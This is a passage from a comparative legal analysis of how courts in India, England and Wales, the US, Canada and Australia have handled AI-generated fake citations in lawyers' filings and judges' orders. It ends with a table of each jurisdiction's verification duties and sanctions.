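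Mullen did not decide whether the junior associate had been honest. The 59 pages of chat could be read as an attempt to invent a cover story, but the associate had also typed that "we dont want to mislead". The associate had not given evidence, and a fair inquiry would have taken more court time over a mistake that did little harm. Mullen therefore considered contempt proceedings disproportionate and left the question to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), to which the firm had already reported itself.

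The clients still got most of what they asked for, and the firm agreed to pay their extra costs. Mullen added that a truthful explanation and an apology after the first letter might have ended the matter. That comment gives lawyers a reason to own up early, unlike the Indian judges' remark in May about late apologies.

The application also had no opponent to check the rule, so the judge was the only safeguard. Mason writes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that barely a week passes in England and Wales without another judgment admonishing someone for misusing AI, but that most earlier cases involved individuals. *Cork* involved a large firm whose written policy warned staff about hallucinations.

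### A law firm whose AI cannot suggest cases

In its July ruling, the Supreme Court of India also mentions Garfield Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised the firm in 2025 after checking how it would manage hallucinations. The court quotes the SRA's announcement that the system "will not be able to propose relevant case law". The system needs the client's approval for each step, and named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. The firm has since reportedly won a county court case over an unpaid fee.

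This restriction removes the most obvious source of invented cases. It suits debt claims, which usually depend on a contract and an unpaid bill, much better than constitutional petitions. It would not have prevented the mistake in *Cork*, where the program invented a rule and no case law was involved.

### British judges in Chandigarh

On 9 March 2026, about three weeks after Chief Justice Kant's remarks, Indian, British and American judges discussed the future of their work at a panel in Chandigarh. The Chandigarh International Arbitration Centre organised the panel with India's International Disputes Week (Chishti, 2026, *Hybrid Hearings Are Here To Stay, AI Cannot Replace Human Adjudication*).

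Sukhi Gill, a British tribunal judge, said that AI-produced content had embarrassed advocates in court several times. According to Bar and Bench's *Don't become an 'artificial lawyer'* (2026), she urged lawyers to check such content against the legislation and the cases it was "throwing up". Jinder Singh Boora, a circuit judge in Walsall and Birmingham, was comfortable with a document written entirely by AI, as long as the person responsible verified that it was "100 percent correct".

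In the reported remarks, the American panellist, Manpreet Monica Singh of Texas, does not warn about AI, although Bar and Bench describes the judges as urging caution "in unison". Boora was also more relaxed than Kant had been in February.

### American courts and the cover-up

American judges often punish what lawyers do after the mistake more severely than the mistake itself. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, court-appointed special master Wilner pointed out two problems in a brief. The lawyers, some of them from the large firm K&L Gates, removed those two and resubmitted the brief with at least six AI errors remaining, without mentioning AI. Wilner imposed sanctions on their client's case and ordered the lawyers' firms to pay about $31,000.

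By contrast, a New York judge found no bad faith in *United States v. Cohen* (2024), where a defence lawyer had told the court that she couldn't verify citations in a colleague's brief. In 2023, a Texas appeals court received a filing that cited nonexistent cases and chose not to report the lawyer to the state bar.

A litigant can also lose a case over fake citations. A Missouri court dismissed an appeal in *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024) because the litigant's brief contained many fake citations. In April 2025, a federal court in Nevada ended *Saxena v. Martinez Hernandez* after the litigant refused to accept responsibility for AI-generated cases. The judge treated this as one of several abusive tactics.

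Some American judges tried certificates like the one in India's draft regulations. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human would check whatever it wrote. Later that year the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar rule. Many lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024. India's advocates-on-record made much the same objection two years later. The American certificates were better designed than the main Indian provision because lawyers who disclosed using AI also had to certify that its output would be checked.

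### Canada and Australia

In *Zhang v. Chen*, a 2024 parenting dispute in British Columbia, a lawyer named Ke cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented. She apologised and wrote that she had not meant to mislead anyone, but Justice Masuhara made her pay for the extra work the fakes had caused. He also ordered her to review all her files before the court and report any others containing AI-generated citations. This order is useful because a lawyer who files one unchecked citation has quite possibly filed more. Forey, for instance, had put nonexistent cases before a second English court. Indian courts have not publicly made such an order.

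In *Ko v. Li* (2025), Justice Myers of Ontario wrote that lawyers must read cases before submitting them as precedents. This standard covers invented passages as well as invented cases, because looking up a case name would not satisfy it.

In Australia, Judge Skaros referred a lawyer to the regulator in *Valu v. Minister for Immigration* (2025) for citing nonexistent cases and quotations, and stressed the public interest in reporting a growing problem. Since February 2025, New South Wales has required anyone who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions for its Supreme Court to verify in the document that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. Checking them only with another AI tool does not count. India's committee could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

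### When the judge's own order contains the fake

The closest foreign match to India's "no decision" rule comes from the US state of Georgia. Judges there sometimes ask the winning lawyer to draft the order they will sign, so a fake citation can pass from the lawyer's draft into the court's decision.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a wife wanted to reopen a divorce that her husband had obtained without finding her to deliver the papers. The trial judge refused, in an order that the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted and that relied on two invented cases. The wife appealed, calling the order "void on its face". The appeal court set the order aside on a narrower ground and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. An appeal court normally presumes that a trial judge followed the law. The two fake cases, apparently the only ones the order cited, rebutted that presumption and left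 nothing the appeal court could meaningfully review.

The husband's lawyer had answered the appeal with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One invented citation supported her request for legal fees. Judge Watkins fined her $2,500, the maximum. In a footnote, the judge compared the brief's 73% error rate with research in which chatbots hallucinated at least 75% of the time, and took the similarity as a sign of AI use. The similarity is weak evidence because the research tested answers about courts' core rulings, not citations in briefs.

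In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial judge's order because it contained "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations". All the justices agreed with that part of the decision. The order, issued in September 2025, had refused a new trial to Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely prepared the order with AI. The Supreme Court questioned nine citations in it, and Leslie then identified 12 more cases in her trial briefs that did not support her points. The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training before she could return.

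The justices did not ask whether Payne would have lost anyway. Their decision is like the Indian one in that respect, but broader because it also covers real cases cited for points they do not support. However, the justices relied on the number of bad citations and did not set a rule for an order with only one. They also sensibly barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the new order.

Starting again was also fairer in *Payne* than in the Essel case. In *Payne*, the State's prosecutor had put the fake citations into the order, so the party at fault lost the benefit of it. In the Essel case, the bank lost its order over fake cases that, according to its affidavit, it had never cited.

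In a third Georgia case, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided in June 2026, the trial court had signed an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer that contained at least one hallucinated case. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the appeal court as saying that the order also misquoted real cases and ignored binding Georgia precedent. Because of these other errors, the case is poor evidence that one fake alone would have been enough.

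Berman also mentions a case he covered in March 2026, in which a litigant forfeited the claim that a court had erred by relying on fictional cases. A party who doesn't raise an objection properly can forfeit it, which means losing the right to make it. India's courts could apply the same rule to a party who notices a fake citation but objects only after losing.

English judges have rejected the argument that a fake citation does no harm if the legal point is right. Forey's side compared her citations to a wrongly labelled tin with the correct product inside, which Sharp and Johnson said "entirely misses the point". In *Bandla v. Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), a former solicitor who had cited 25 nonexistent cases argued that the substance of his appeal was sound, but Justice Fordham struck out his grounds of appeal. These rulings concern a party's filings, and they do not establish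 that a judge's decision must be set aside because of one fake citation.

None of these foreign courts has adopted India's rule that even "an iota" of fake material can undo a decision. Georgia's courts come closest, but the orders they set aside either had many bad citations or had no real case to support them.

| Place | What the lawyer must do | Fault needed for punishment | What happens to the case or decision |
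|---|---|---|---|
| India | Verify AI-generated precedents before citing them | Failure to verify is misconduct, with no mention of intent | A higher court must set aside a decision that relied on any trace of fake AI material |
| England and Wales | Check AI research, including other people's, against authoritative sources | Negligence can lead to costs or a referral, but contempt requires knowledge or no honest belief | A court can strike out a party's grounds, but the applicants in *Cork* still got their order |
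| Georgia | Check filings for truth and accuracy | Failure to verify led to a suspension in *Payne* | Appeal courts set aside orders with numerous bad citations, or with fakes that prevented proper review |
| US federal courts | Make sure filings are accurate | Varies, but bad faith and concealment count heavily | A judge can end a party's case, as in *Saxena* |
| Canada | Read cases before submitting them | The lawyer in *Zhang* paid costs although she said she had not meant to mislead | The consequences in *Zhang* fell on the lawyer |
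| Australia | In New South Wales, verify AI-assisted submissions and state this in the document | The judge in *Valu* left discipline to the regulator | The consequences in *Valu* fell on the lawyer |
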